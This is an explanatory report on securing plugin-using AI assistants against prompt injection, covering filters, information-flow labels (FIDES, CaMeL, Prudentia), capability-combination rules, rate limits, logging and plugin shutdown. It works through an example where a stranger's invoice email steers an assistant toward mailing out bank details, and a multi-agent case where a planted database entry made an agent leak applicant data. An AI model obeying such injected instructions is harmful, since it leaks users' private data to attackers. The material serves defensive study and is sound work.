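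One filter can weaken another defence. In an earlier version of Gray Swan's coding test, the cybersecurity filter redirected 95% of Fable 5.1's requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Attacks succeeded in 9.8% of the redirected requests and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The filter was meant to stop users from misusing the assistant, but it moved them to a model that outsiders could manipulate more easily. Redirection made no such difference on Gray Swan's main benchmark, so the effect depends on the attacks. Providers should still test their filters together.

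Filters may also work less well in some languages. Liu didn't compare languages, but found that detectors work best on text similar to their training examples. A detector trained mainly on English could therefore miss an attack in a Polish invoice, or flag harmless Polish invoices more often. A single worldwide error rate would hide such differences, so providers should publish rates for each major language.

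### The privacy cost of inspection

A filter on tool results has to process every message the mail plugin returns, including the harmless ones. This adds little exposure if the filter runs on the provider's machines and keeps nothing, because the text passes through those machines anyway. The main risk comes from storing the text afterwards.

OpenAI's later moderation of tool calls, for example, needs stored traffic. Its compliance logs, which business customers can export to their own monitoring systems, record a plugin's inputs and outputs along with the user's email address. For the invoice task, the log could hold the text of all six messages. An administrator investigating a theft would need that record, but it also lets colleagues with access to the logs read the mail and gives an intruder a second place to steal it from.

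A provider can make data retention a condition of using a model. Customers had to accept 30 days of data retention to use Fable 5, according to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A law firm that had promised its clients not to leave copies of their data with outside companies would have had to use a different model.

A provider could reduce the exposure by storing only the filter's score, the time and the tool's name, and keeping the text for a few days if the filter raises an alarm. With the 1% filter, the provider would still keep the text of about 10,000 results a day, nearly all of them harmless. It would also have no text from the attacks the filter missed, which investigators would need most.

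## Rules that track where data came from

Unlike a filter, information-flow control (IFC) works without detecting that the stranger's paragraph is an attack, because its rules depend only on the paragraph having arrived in an email. The platform labels each piece of data, carries the labels along as the model works, and checks them before each tool call. It can then block a call that would send out the bank details, even if the model follows the stranger's instructions completely. Computer scientists have studied the method since the 1970s, but its use with language models is recent.

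### The rule in symbols

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data a label for trustworthiness and a label for secrecy. In simplified notation:

```
label(x) = (t, R)
```

Here x is a piece of data, and t is either T (trusted) or U (untrusted, meaning an outsider could have written it). R is the set of people who may read x.

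When the model combines two pieces of data, the result is labeled with the restrictions of both. It is trusted only if both inputs were, and only people allowed to read both inputs may read it. If Ann and Ben may read one document, and Ben and Carla another, only Ben may read a summary of both.

Before a tool sends data d to a set of recipients S, the platform checks two conditions:

```
trust:    t(c) = T
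secrecy:  S ⊆ R(d)
```

The symbol c stands for everything that influenced the choice of tool and recipient, and S ⊆ R(d) means that every recipient may read d. The strict rule requires both the condition on c and S ⊆ R(d). *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) accepts either one for tools that send data out. A user can then send bank details to a new accountant, because the decision came from the user and not from an email.

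### The invoice attack, line by line

Costa and colleagues take the readers of an email to be its sender and recipients. On that basis, the labels in the invoice example develop like this:

| Step | Trust | Who may read it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks for a summary | T | Anyone | |
| `read_mail` returns a supplier's invoice | U | User, supplier | |
| `read_mail` returns the stranger's email | U | User, stranger | |
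| `read_mail` returns a message from the bank with the account details | U | User, bank | |
| The model has now read all of these | U | User | |
| `send_mail` would send the account details to the stranger | U | User | Refused |
| The assistant shows the summary to the user | U | User | Permitted |

The `send_mail` call fails both conditions. An outsider's text influenced it, and the stranger isn't allowed to read the bank's message. The summary also contains untrusted text, but it passes because Costa and colleagues don't apply the trust condition to answers and the only recipient is the user. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* suggests treating links to unapproved sites as public channels, so the secrecy condition would block a web image in the answer if its address contained the account number.

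The same rule also blocks some legitimate requests. Suppose the user asks the assistant to tell the paper supplier about the 40 boxes, and the supplier's address appears only in the invoice. The address is untrusted, so the strict rule blocks the email. Under the looser rule, the result depends on what else the model has read. If it has read only the supplier's invoice, the supplier is allowed to read the draft, so the email can be sent. If it has read all six messages, only the user is allowed to read the draft, even if the draft mentions nothing but paper.

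Microsoft describes a similar case in which the refusal is right. An assistant that answers email reads a colleague's preview of quarterly sales, then a question from Marco, another colleague, who isn't allowed to see the figures. The labels block the reply to Marco. They record what the model read but not what it used, so they don't distinguish a leaked sales figure from a complaint about paper.

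### CaMeL: planning before reading

If the model reads one untrusted email, everything it does afterwards is untrusted. CaMeL, published by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind in 2025, avoids this by keeping the mail away from the model that makes the plan. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its design, which works in these steps:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. It sees no mail.
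2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs to interpret some text, it passes the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools. The answer goes into a variable whose contents the privileged model never sees.
4. The interpreter records where each variable came from and who may read it, and checks a policy before each tool call.

For the invoice task, the program might be:

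```
found   = search_mail("invoice unpaid")
mails   = [read_mail(m) for m in found]
summary = quarantined_model("List supplier, amount, due date", mails)
show(summary)
```

Only the quarantined model reads the stranger's paragraph. The paragraph can make the summary false, but it can't add a `send_mail` line to the program, because the program has already been written.

The division into two models comes from Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). His *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack that this division alone does not stop. A user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder. The plan correctly includes sending an email, so an attacker only has to make the quarantined model return a different address. CaMeL's interpreter records that the address came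 from an email, and a policy can require the user's approval unless the address is already trusted. Under such a policy, the user must also approve Bob's real address if it is not already trusted.

CaMeL has stopped nearly every attack in published tests, but it leaves some harmless tasks unfinished. *SecureClaw* (2026) reran it on AgentDojo, the simulated tasks that Liu used to test detectors. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. *SecureClaw* presents a competing system, which completed 59. It also ran CaMeL through an adapter, which may have reduced the number of tasks CaMeL completed.

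In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on industrial maintenance tasks divided among several agents. Giving each agent CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They ran CaMeL without data policies, so these losses come from planning without seeing the data, and adding policies could increase them.

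In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the same setup cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks even without CaMeL, so for that model the test showed a drawback to using CaMeL and no benefit. However, the attacks were fixed, and an attacker who adapts might do better.

The extra computation is considerable. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median AgentDojo task, using GPT-4o. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) estimates that the split roughly doubles the number of model calls, and that the quarantined model could take over ten seconds to review ten emails. According to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), most of the cost when CaMeL operates a computer comes from the planning model, because its program has to cover every situation that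 might arise.

CaMeL's guarantee holds only if the user's request and the tool descriptions are trustworthy and the policies are correct. It also covers only one agent at a time, which matters for plugins that bundle sub-agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked three CaMeL agents to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. A planted database entry contained an instruction to send the data to an outside email address. The coordinating agent pasted the database text into its instruction to the notification agent, which treated it as a request from its own user and sent the email. When the researchers passed data between agents separately from instructions, no attack in their benchmark succeeded.

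### FIDES: tracking labels during the run

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the model keep planning as results arrive. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the model's current context, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model then has three options:

- It can pass the variable to another tool unread.
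- It can have a quarantined model answer a question about the contents, and store the answer in a new variable.
- It can open the variable, after which its context carries the stricter label and some tools become unavailable.

FIDES can also restrict the quarantined model's answer to a fixed format. If the user wants a reminder whenever an invoice is overdue, the planning model needs only a yes or no. An attacker could make that answer wrong but couldn't fit an instruction into it. A policy may therefore let the planning model act on a yes-or-no answer even if it forbids acting on free text.

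Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The percentages below are averages over the benchmark's four environments. The attack counts exclude cases that the researchers inspected and judged not to be real successes.

| Agent | Harmless tasks completed, no policy checks | With policy checks | Successful attacks, no policy checks | With policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 84% | 42% | 152 | 0 |
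| Agent that can pass variables but never open or query them | 47% | 46% | 0 | 0 |
| FIDES | 61% | 50% | 21 | 0 |

The policy checks stop the attacks, and hiding data in variables lets the agent complete some tasks that the checks would otherwise block. When both used o1, a stronger model, FIDES with checks had a task completion rate 16 percentage points higher than an ordinary agent with checks.

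The zeros depend on good labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, so no attack could arrive through a field marked as trusted. A platform provider can't know in advance which fields attackers will use.

FIDES also assumes honest tool descriptions, so its guarantee doesn't cover a malicious notes plugin whose description asks for payment emails. Its secrecy guarantee covers copied data, but not what an observer can infer from the assistant's actions. If the assistant opened one web page when an account number was even and another when it was odd, the site's owner could learn which it was without receiving any digits. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) warns that attackers can make this kind of leak efficient. Costa and colleagues accept the gap because closing it would rule out almost any outside call after the assistant had read something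 private.

They didn't optimize FIDES for speed, and each question to the quarantined model adds a step and uses more tokens.

### How many tasks are lost for good

As models improve, they should be able to complete some of the lost tasks. In AgentDojo's workspace environment, which includes email and calendars, 95% of the tasks don't require the planning model to see any untrusted text. FIDES completed only 59% with GPT-4o, and it often failed because the model confused variables or opened them unnecessarily.

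Other tasks conflict with the rule itself. In the banking environment, 44% of tasks depend on the content of the data, and many require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Paying a bill is one example, and the labels can't distinguish it from following a stranger's instructions. A better model won't help with these tasks unless someone relaxes the policy.

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) reports the same conflict in a newer design that also labels data saved between requests. In its example, an agent stores an invoice with an attacker's account number on Monday, and the user asks the agent to pay that invoice on Tuesday. On AgentDojo, turning on the label checks reduced successful attacks to zero but cut completed tasks from 53.0% to 29.0%.

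Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons are unfair, because an agent without labels should ask a person to approve every consequential action. In their tests with o3-mini, an ordinary agent finished 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks without any approvals, FIDES finished 50.1%, and their own successor, Prudentia, finished 59.1%. Prudentia does better because its model has access to the policies and plans around them.

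That point is fair for companies that require approval for every write. It is weaker where a classifier has already replaced most approvals, as in Claude Code's auto mode, because the ordinary agent then finishes far more than 24.3% of its tasks without interruption.

Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse an untrusted message, which means treating it as trusted from then on. If an email lists ten jobs, the user answers one question instead of ten. But a user who endorses the stranger's email by mistake has approved whatever it asks for. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) recommends endorsing data only for a defined purpose, which would limit the damage.

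Two other designs from 2026 try to make refusals less disruptive. CaMeLoT checks CaMeL's whole program before any tool runs, so the model can repair a forbidden plan without wasting calls. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) returns a list of permitted next steps with each refusal, such as getting approval for that one call or reading the risky document in a separate branch. It completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks and allowed no attacks in 1,320 protected runs, though part of the test was a benchmark the team had designed.

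### Restricting combinations

A much simpler rule limits which capabilities an assistant can combine, without tracking individual pieces of data. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) uses a similar list and allows an agent at most two of the three properties per session. According to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*, an agent that needs all three for a task should work under supervision, such as human approval. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changing things as well as communicating, so deleting mail would count.

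An ordinary mail plugin has all three properties by itself:

| Tools available | Private data | Untrusted content | Outside communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| `search_mail`, `read_mail`, `send_mail` | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `search_mail`, `read_mail` | Yes | Yes | Only through other routes, such as web images |
| `search_mail`, `read_mail`, `create_note` | Yes | Yes | Yes, to the notes plugin's developer |

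`read_mail` alone accounts for two of them, since a mailbox holds both private messages and text from strangers. Meta's opening example is an email assistant that reads new mail, searches the inbox and sends replies. A provider that applied the rule strictly would have to supervise every session with a full mail plugin, or remove `send_mail`. Without `send_mail`, the assistant could still summarize the invoice but couldn't send the query about the 40 boxes.

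An agent with only two of the three properties can still do harm. For example, an assistant with only `search_mail` and `read_mail` can still put a stranger's account number in its summary. A diagram in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) therefore overstates the rule by labeling any pair "Safe". Meta more carefully describes the rule as a way to avoid the most serious consequences.

The limit also applies to each session separately, but saved data can carry over from one session to the next. In the example from Girrens and Wang, Monday's session reads the hostile invoice and Tuesday's makes the payment. A provider would have to treat anything saved from an earlier session as untrusted content in the new one.

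The combination rule is much easier to introduce than full labelling, because the provider needs only a few facts about each tool. As a compromise, the provider can leave `send_mail` available until the model has read both private and untrusted text, and then require approval. This is information-flow control with a single label for the whole session. It lets a user dictate an email without interruption, but after the first `read_mail` call it is as strict as the combination rule.

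### Use in Microsoft's products

Microsoft has begun to put these rules into products. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was available as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, its kit for building agents. The company also worked with GitHub to add optional labels to the results of GitHub's MCP server. An experimental setting in GitHub's Copilot command-line tool keeps one label for the whole context and checks it before certain calls. This check would block the 2025 attack in which text from a public repository led an assistant to leak private repositories.

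The command-line tool's checks don't yet cover all of GitHub's tools or any other company's MCP server. Labelling one company's own data in a trial is also much easier than labelling a directory of plugins from hundreds of developers.

Agent Framework treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public by default, which is risky. If a developer forgot to label `read_mail`, the stranger's email would count as trusted and the bank details as public. Microsoft has asked developers whether the framework should assume the worst instead, as the Model Context Protocol does for missing annotations. It should for third-party plugins, even though more calls would need approval at first.

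### What developers would have to supply

To add a server to Microsoft's experimental labelling gateway, someone has to provide a description of each tool's result format, a function that labels its results, and a policy. For the 7,517 tools that PromptArmor counted in Claude's directory, that would be about 22,500 items to write and keep current. CaMeL needs the result formats too, because its program has to handle results that the planning model never sees.

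Existing annotations could replace some of this work. Microsoft suggests treating results as untrusted if `openWorldHint` is true, and as private if the tool requires a login. But under OpenAI's labelling rules, `read_mail` could be classed as a source of trusted text, so a provider would need a separate label for whether a tool can return text written by outsiders.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that the protocol require such labels. It acknowledges that a company can probably trust the labels on its own tools, but that an open market would need a further safeguard, such as certification. Reviewers could check the labels a tool declares, but not the labels on every result it later returns.

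### Who would write the policies

CaMeL leaves much of the work of setting security policies to users. This worries Willison, who still finds such policies hard to get right after two decades of experience. Girrens and Wang give the job to whoever deploys the agent. Microsoft's prototype lets MCP servers publish policies for their own tools, but then the developer of `create_note` could decide which private data the tool may receive. A provider could reasonably accept a developer's policy only where it is stricter than the provider's own.

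The provider is best placed to write the defaults, because the same few rules suit most mail plugins. It can't know whether Marco may see the sales figures, so a company's administrator has to supply such exceptions. A freelancer has no administrator and would rely on the defaults alone. A workable default for mail would treat every message as untrusted, let the assistant reply to a sender using only that sender's message, and ask the user before sending any other email. The assistant could then send the reply about the 40 boxes without asking, provided the platform labels each message separately and the draft uses only the supplier's invoice.

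## Rate limits, monitoring and shutdown

A default that lets the assistant reply to any sender without asking also lets it reply to every sender in the mailbox. If the model misread its task and sent a thousand suppliers a needless reply, the labels would permit each email, because they don't count how many came before. A provider can restrain the total with four kinds of limit:

- A rate limit caps the number of calls in a short period. Users of Buildkite, a service for building and testing software, can each make 50 requests a minute through its MCP server, according to Buildkite's *Remote MCP server rate limits*.
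- A quota caps use over a longer period. Google lets a Workspace account send 2,000 emails in any 24 hours, or 500 during a trial.
- A spending cap limits cost. For programmers who use Claude directly, Anthropic's *Rate limits* sets it at $500 a month for an organization on the lowest standard tier.
- A limit on simultaneous calls caps how many can be unfinished at once. On that same tier, an organization can have 200,000 batch requests waiting.

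Companies use these words loosely. Google, for example, calls its per-minute limits on Gmail's programming interface quotas.

A provider can apply any of these limits to a user, a plugin, an organization or a single tool. Splunk's *Beta feature* describes a trial in which administrators can limit a whole MCP server, individual tools, or both. If a hostile email reaches 100 employees and the mail plugin has only a per-user limit, the attacker gets 100 separate allowances. A limit on the whole organization caps the total, but one employee's runaway task can then use up everybody's share. OpenAI's *Rate limits* describes limits for organizations and projects, not for users, so programmers who share a project run this risk. A provider can reduce both problems by combining per-user and organization-wide limits.

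### The token bucket

A token bucket enforces an average rate while allowing short bursts. The tokens are permits, unrelated to the chunks of text that models process. Anthropic uses a token bucket to limit direct access to Claude.

1. The bucket starts full, with b tokens.
2. Each call removes one token.
3. New tokens arrive at a steady rate r. Any that don't fit are lost.
4. If the bucket is empty, the platform delays or refuses the call.

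In a period of length t, a user can spend only the tokens that were in the bucket at the start, which number at most b, and those that arrive later, which number at most rt. Therefore

calls in time t ≤ b + rt.

A limit with a capacity of 20 calls and a refill rate of 10 a minute allows at most 20 + 10 × 30 = 320 calls in 30 minutes. Without the limit, a program making five calls a second would make 9,000. If each call cost two cents, the limit would reduce the bill from $180 to $6.40. It would reduce bulk copying and spam in the same proportion.

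The invoice summary needs seven calls, so it fits within the initial burst and finishes without delay. A limit of one call every six seconds would allow the same average rate but spread the seven calls over 36 seconds.

However, the stranger needs only one `send_mail` call to get the bank details. Any limit that lets the user send email at all will let that call through.

Providers also have to decide what happens to calls over the limit. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a textbook chapter on network traffic, lists three options: hold the excess, drop it, or let it through with a mark. Holding has an advantage for `send_mail` because the user can cancel a waiting message, and legitimate messages still go out. A mark could trigger a closer check.

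The chapter also explains that the limits of separate buckets add up. Five plugins, each with the bucket above, could together make 1,600 calls in half an hour. A provider can require each call to pass a second, slower bucket. If the second bucket held 100 tokens and refilled at 100 a day, a plugin could make only 102 calls in the first half hour.

Splunk's trial uses fixed windows instead, so the count resets at set times. With a limit of 10 calls per one-minute window, a program could make 10 calls in the last second of one window and 10 more in the first second of the next. Splunk also counts calls separately on each machine in an installation, so three machines could together allow three times the stated limit.

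### Limits on calls, messages, recipients and money

A limit on requests does little if one request can return a thousand messages, so Slack limits both the number of requests and the number of messages each returns. Under Slack's *Rate limit changes for non-Marketplace apps* (2025), new installations of commercial apps that Slack hasn't approved for its marketplace can make one request a minute for conversation history, with at most 15 messages in each. A company's internal apps can make at least 50 requests a minute, with up to 1,000 messages in each. At those rates, an unapproved app could retrieve 450 messages in half an hour, while an internal app could retrieve 1.5 million. Slack said it wanted to prevent unvetted apps from copying data in bulk.

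Even the lower limit permits 21,600 messages a day, so an attacker could still copy a small company's conversations over time. According to Slack's *Rate limits*, Slack generally counts each app's use separately in each workspace, so an app with many customers gets a separate allowance for each one.

The table uses invented limits to compare what each unit would achieve for the mail plugin and for a payment plugin.

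| Limit | What it restrains | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 10 `read_mail` calls a minute | Copying a mailbox through many small calls | One call that returns many messages |
| 15 messages a minute | Copying a mailbox quickly by any method | The one message with the bank details |
| 2 new outside recipients a day | Spam and mass fraud | One email to the stranger |
| $500 in payments a day | The total loss from false invoices | A false invoice for $499 |

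A limit on recipients controls spam better than a limit on calls. Google allows up to 500 outside recipients on a single message, so one `send_mail` call could reach 500 people.

A limit on money is the most useful of the four where it applies, because it restricts the harm directly. If a company connected its own payment system as a custom plugin, a daily cap of $500 would hold losses to that amount each day, however many calls an attacker made. The company would need to approve larger invoices by hand. This kind of limit wouldn't protect bank details, because a thief who obtains them once can keep them.

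A cap on the size of each tool result also loosely limits how much data calls can return. In July 2026, Anthropic gave this cap as about 150,000 characters for Claude's chat apps, so 320 calls could return about 48 million characters.

### Who publishes limits on tool calls

The platform, the developer's server and the connected service can each count requests. The Model Context Protocol requires servers to limit request rates, and Anthropic and OpenAI leave much of the rate limiting to those servers. Anthropic says it provides no rate limiting or protection against floods of traffic for MCP servers. OpenAI describes how its apps pace their requests, but its white paper gives no maximum number of calls. Most published figures come from companies that run servers, such as Buildkite. Vaam's *Rate limits* lists stricter limits for tools that change data than for tools that read it. Google's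 *Usage limits* lists per-project and per-user quotas for its Docs MCP server.

| Server or platform | Limit on plugin calls | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Buildkite | 50 a minute | Each user |
| Vaam, reading | 60 a minute and 1,000 an hour | Each user |
| Vaam, writing | 10 a minute and 200 an hour | Each user |
| Splunk | None unless an administrator sets one | The server or a tool |
| Anthropic's chat apps | No rate limit for servers, but each call must finish within 5 minutes | Each call |

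Separate limits for write actions make sense because a needless search usually does less harm than a needless email. These limits have also become easier to apply, because the July 2026 version of the protocol puts the tool's name in a header outside the message body of each call. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, notes that intermediary software can therefore limit calls without reading the body, which may contain private text.

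Developers who want per-user limits for Claude must use OAuth, because Anthropic doesn't otherwise identify the user to the server. An open weather server can set only one limit for everyone, so one heavy user could block the rest. Limits by network address could also force unrelated users to share an allowance. Vaam, for example, allows 120 requests a minute from one address, but Claude's remote calls come from Anthropic's machines.

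### When a connected service refuses requests

Limits at the connected service can restrain a dishonest developer in ways the platform's limits can't. If the mail plugin's server downloads ten thousand messages to answer one search, the platform counts one call, but the mail service can count every download. Google allows a program 6,000 units of Gmail use per minute for each user and 1,200,000 per minute across all users. If more than 200 honest users reached their individual limits at once, they would start to slow each other down.

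A service throttles a program when it temporarily refuses or slows requests over a limit. OpenAI says its apps reduce throttling in these ways:

1. They begin with a small search that returns only metadata, such as titles and dates.
2. They fetch only the items needed for the answer.
3. They group requests and space them out.
4. For synced data, they fetch only what has changed since the last update.
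5. After a refusal, they follow the service's instructions on waiting, and lengthen the delay after each further refusal, up to a maximum number of attempts.

The delays between retries might be one second, then two, four and eight. OpenAI adds a random amount to each so that many programs don't all retry at the same moment. OpenAI's *Production notes on GPT Actions*, which covers an older way of connecting ChatGPT to outside services, similarly says that ChatGPT sends fewer requests after repeated refusals or server errors.

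Even if OpenAI paces a plugin's requests, a service may still throttle them, because OpenAI can't see the customer's other use of that service. Notion's *Request limits* explains that each connection has its own limit and that all the connections in a workspace share another. A badly written plugin could therefore use up the shared limit and cause Notion to refuse requests from a well-written one.

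Retrying a request can repeat an action that already succeeded. Notion warns that it may save a change and still return an error if it runs out of time preparing the reply. A program that automatically retried would then make the change twice. In a mail service, the same fault could send a supplier the same complaint twice. A platform should therefore check whether a write succeeded before repeating it.

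A developer might try to get around these limits, for example by spreading requests over several accounts. OpenAI's *App submission guidelines* forbid plugins from bypassing a third party's limits. The connected service can detect this more easily than OpenAI can, because it receives the requests.

### What the logs record

OpenAI's compliance logs record the request and the response of each plugin call as separate events. Each event includes the time, the user's email address, the plugin's name, the conversation, and the inputs or outputs. The list of fields in OpenAI's white paper has no separate entry for the tool's name, so a company that wanted an alert for every `send_mail` call might have to recognize those calls from their inputs.

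OpenAI aims for 99% of events to reach a log file within 30 minutes but does not guarantee it. The customer then has to download the file and examine it, or have software do so.

An intruder working under the token bucket above could make 320 calls before the record of the first one reached the company. If the security team then took two hours to notice and ten minutes to switch off the plugin, the total would be 20 + 10 × 160 = 1,620 calls. A lower rate limit reduces the number of calls an intruder can make while monitoring lags. Even a log that arrived within five minutes would be too late to stop the single email to the stranger.

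Afterwards, the company could still search the log for the stranger's address, find out which other employees' assistants had read the same email, and warn those employees. It could also tell the bank which details had leaked. The log would not show what the mail plugin's server did with the messages it handled.

OpenAI doesn't alter log files after writing them, which makes them better evidence, but it keeps them for only 30 days. The system also doesn't supply events from before it began capturing them. A company that discovers in March that someone stole data in January will need its own copies. It is therefore worth setting up the downloads before connecting any plugins, even if the company doesn't plan to read the logs daily. Keeping those copies adds to the loss of privacy from inspection.

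### Looking for unusual activity

Anomaly monitoring compares current activity with what is normal for a user, a plugin or an organization. OpenAI says it has internal systems to detect, flag and block unusual browsing or plugin activity, but the white paper gives no thresholds or error rates.

If an employee's assistant normally reads 20 messages a day and suddenly reads 320 in half an hour, monitoring software could easily detect the change, though the cause might be an annual audit. It would have more trouble detecting the stranger's email, because a message to a new address is ordinary for someone who deals with new suppliers every week, and one message doesn't change the daily total much. Monitoring is therefore best at detecting the same large-scale misuse that rate limits restrain.

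A provider can detect patterns across customers that no single company could see. If assistants at 50 companies each sent one email to the same new address within an hour, each company would see only its own message, while the provider could see all 50. To find such patterns, the provider would have to compare customers' plugin traffic, which some customers might not want.

Users of custom plugins have less help. Anthropic advises them to monitor for unexpected behavior. An administrator can try to do this with logs, but a freelancer would mostly have to rely on visible signs, such as a strange message in the sent folder.

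### Disabling a plugin

If OpenAI suspects that a plugin is malicious or breaks its rules, its white paper lists four things it can do:

- disable the plugin or its interface immediately, with what it calls a kill switch;
- withdraw the plugin's exceptions to the network limits, or tighten those limits;
- remove the plugin from the directory and block future calls to it;
- notify the administrators of affected Enterprise customers.

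Delisting a plugin only keeps new users from finding it, while blocking its calls protects people who have already connected it. The list doesn't mention notifying people with personal accounts, who might need a warning more because they have no security team.

OpenAI says its response times depend on the severity of the incident, but the white paper doesn't state them or describe any plugin OpenAI has removed. Anthropic's directory terms don't give cases or times either. These documents show that the companies have reserved the power to act, but not how quickly they use it. Providers could fix this by publishing the time between the first report and the last permitted call for each serious case.

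A shutdown also leaves some access in place. After a user disconnects a Claude connector, its tokens remain valid in the developer's login system until they expire. The mail plugin's server may have its own access to the mailbox, so after a suspected theft the user should also withdraw the plugin's permission in the mail service's settings. Synced data is easier to remove because OpenAI holds it. When someone disables a synced app, OpenAI promptly deactivates the index and schedules it for deletion.

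Codex keeps installed plugins on the user's computer and records in a local file whether each one is on. OpenAI doesn't explain in the white paper how quickly its kill switch would reach a program running there. Blocking a plugin in ChatGPT also wouldn't stop its server from working with Claude.

### Costs to users

Spending caps can stop a long-running agent for weeks. When an organization with direct access to Claude reaches the cap for its tier, Anthropic pauses the organization's use until the first day of the next month unless it obtains a higher limit. An agent that reached the cap on the 10th could lose three weeks, and its automatic retries would all fail. If it had been sending payment reminders, someone would also have to work out which customers had already received one. A warning at 80% of the cap and a saved record of progress would prevent much of this trouble.

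Large customers hit rate limits during legitimate bulk work. Under the token bucket above, an audit that reads 5,000 invoices would take more than eight hours, compared with about 17 minutes at five calls a second. The provider could raise the limit for one task and one evening, which is safer than raising it permanently because an intruder could use a permanent increase too. Anthropic lets organizations set lower limits for individual workspaces, so that one team's audit doesn't use up another team's share.

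People who use an assistant because of a disability may make far more calls than average. Someone who can't easily use a mouse or read a screen might ask the assistant to open, sort and answer every message. That person would soon reach a limit based on typical use, and suddenly losing the mail plugin could leave them without a practical way to read their mail. Providers should raise such limits on request, without demanding medical proof, and keep reading tools available during an investigation where that is safe.

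### Costs to developers

Because of Slack's lower limits, Dust, which sells AI assistants to companies, temporarily stopped importing Slack data for new customers, split its Slack integration into separate parts, and worked to get a dedicated app into Slack's marketplace. The limits served a security purpose, but they also made Slack's approval much more valuable. Google plans to charge for use of its Workspace APIs above daily thresholds, after 90 days' notice. A small developer with a few heavy users could find that harder to afford than a large company would.

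Removal is a greater danger for a developer with only one product. OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* (2025) provide for 30 days' notice of termination, but also let OpenAI remove an app at any time for any reason, or suspend it immediately if OpenAI decides that the app exposes others to harm. The terms limit OpenAI's total liability to $100, so a developer who lost $20,000 in sales through a mistaken suspension could probably recover very little.

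Under OpenAI's terms, developers can appeal the removal of a server as they would a rejection, and OpenAI says they receive feedback on the checks it failed. Anthropic reserves a similar right to remove software for any reason, including user complaints, without liability. Its directory terms include no appeal process. Both companies also remove unreliable plugins, so a missing plugin was not necessarily malicious.

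Immediate suspension is still justified when there is good evidence of theft, because a provider can restore a plugin it suspended by mistake but can't recall stolen mail. The case is weaker when the only evidence is a few complaints, which a competitor could have written. OpenAI can limit a plugin's functions instead of removing it. If the doubt concerned outgoing email, OpenAI could disable `send_mail`, tell the developer why, and set a deadline for a person to decide. Users could still search for their invoices in the meantime.
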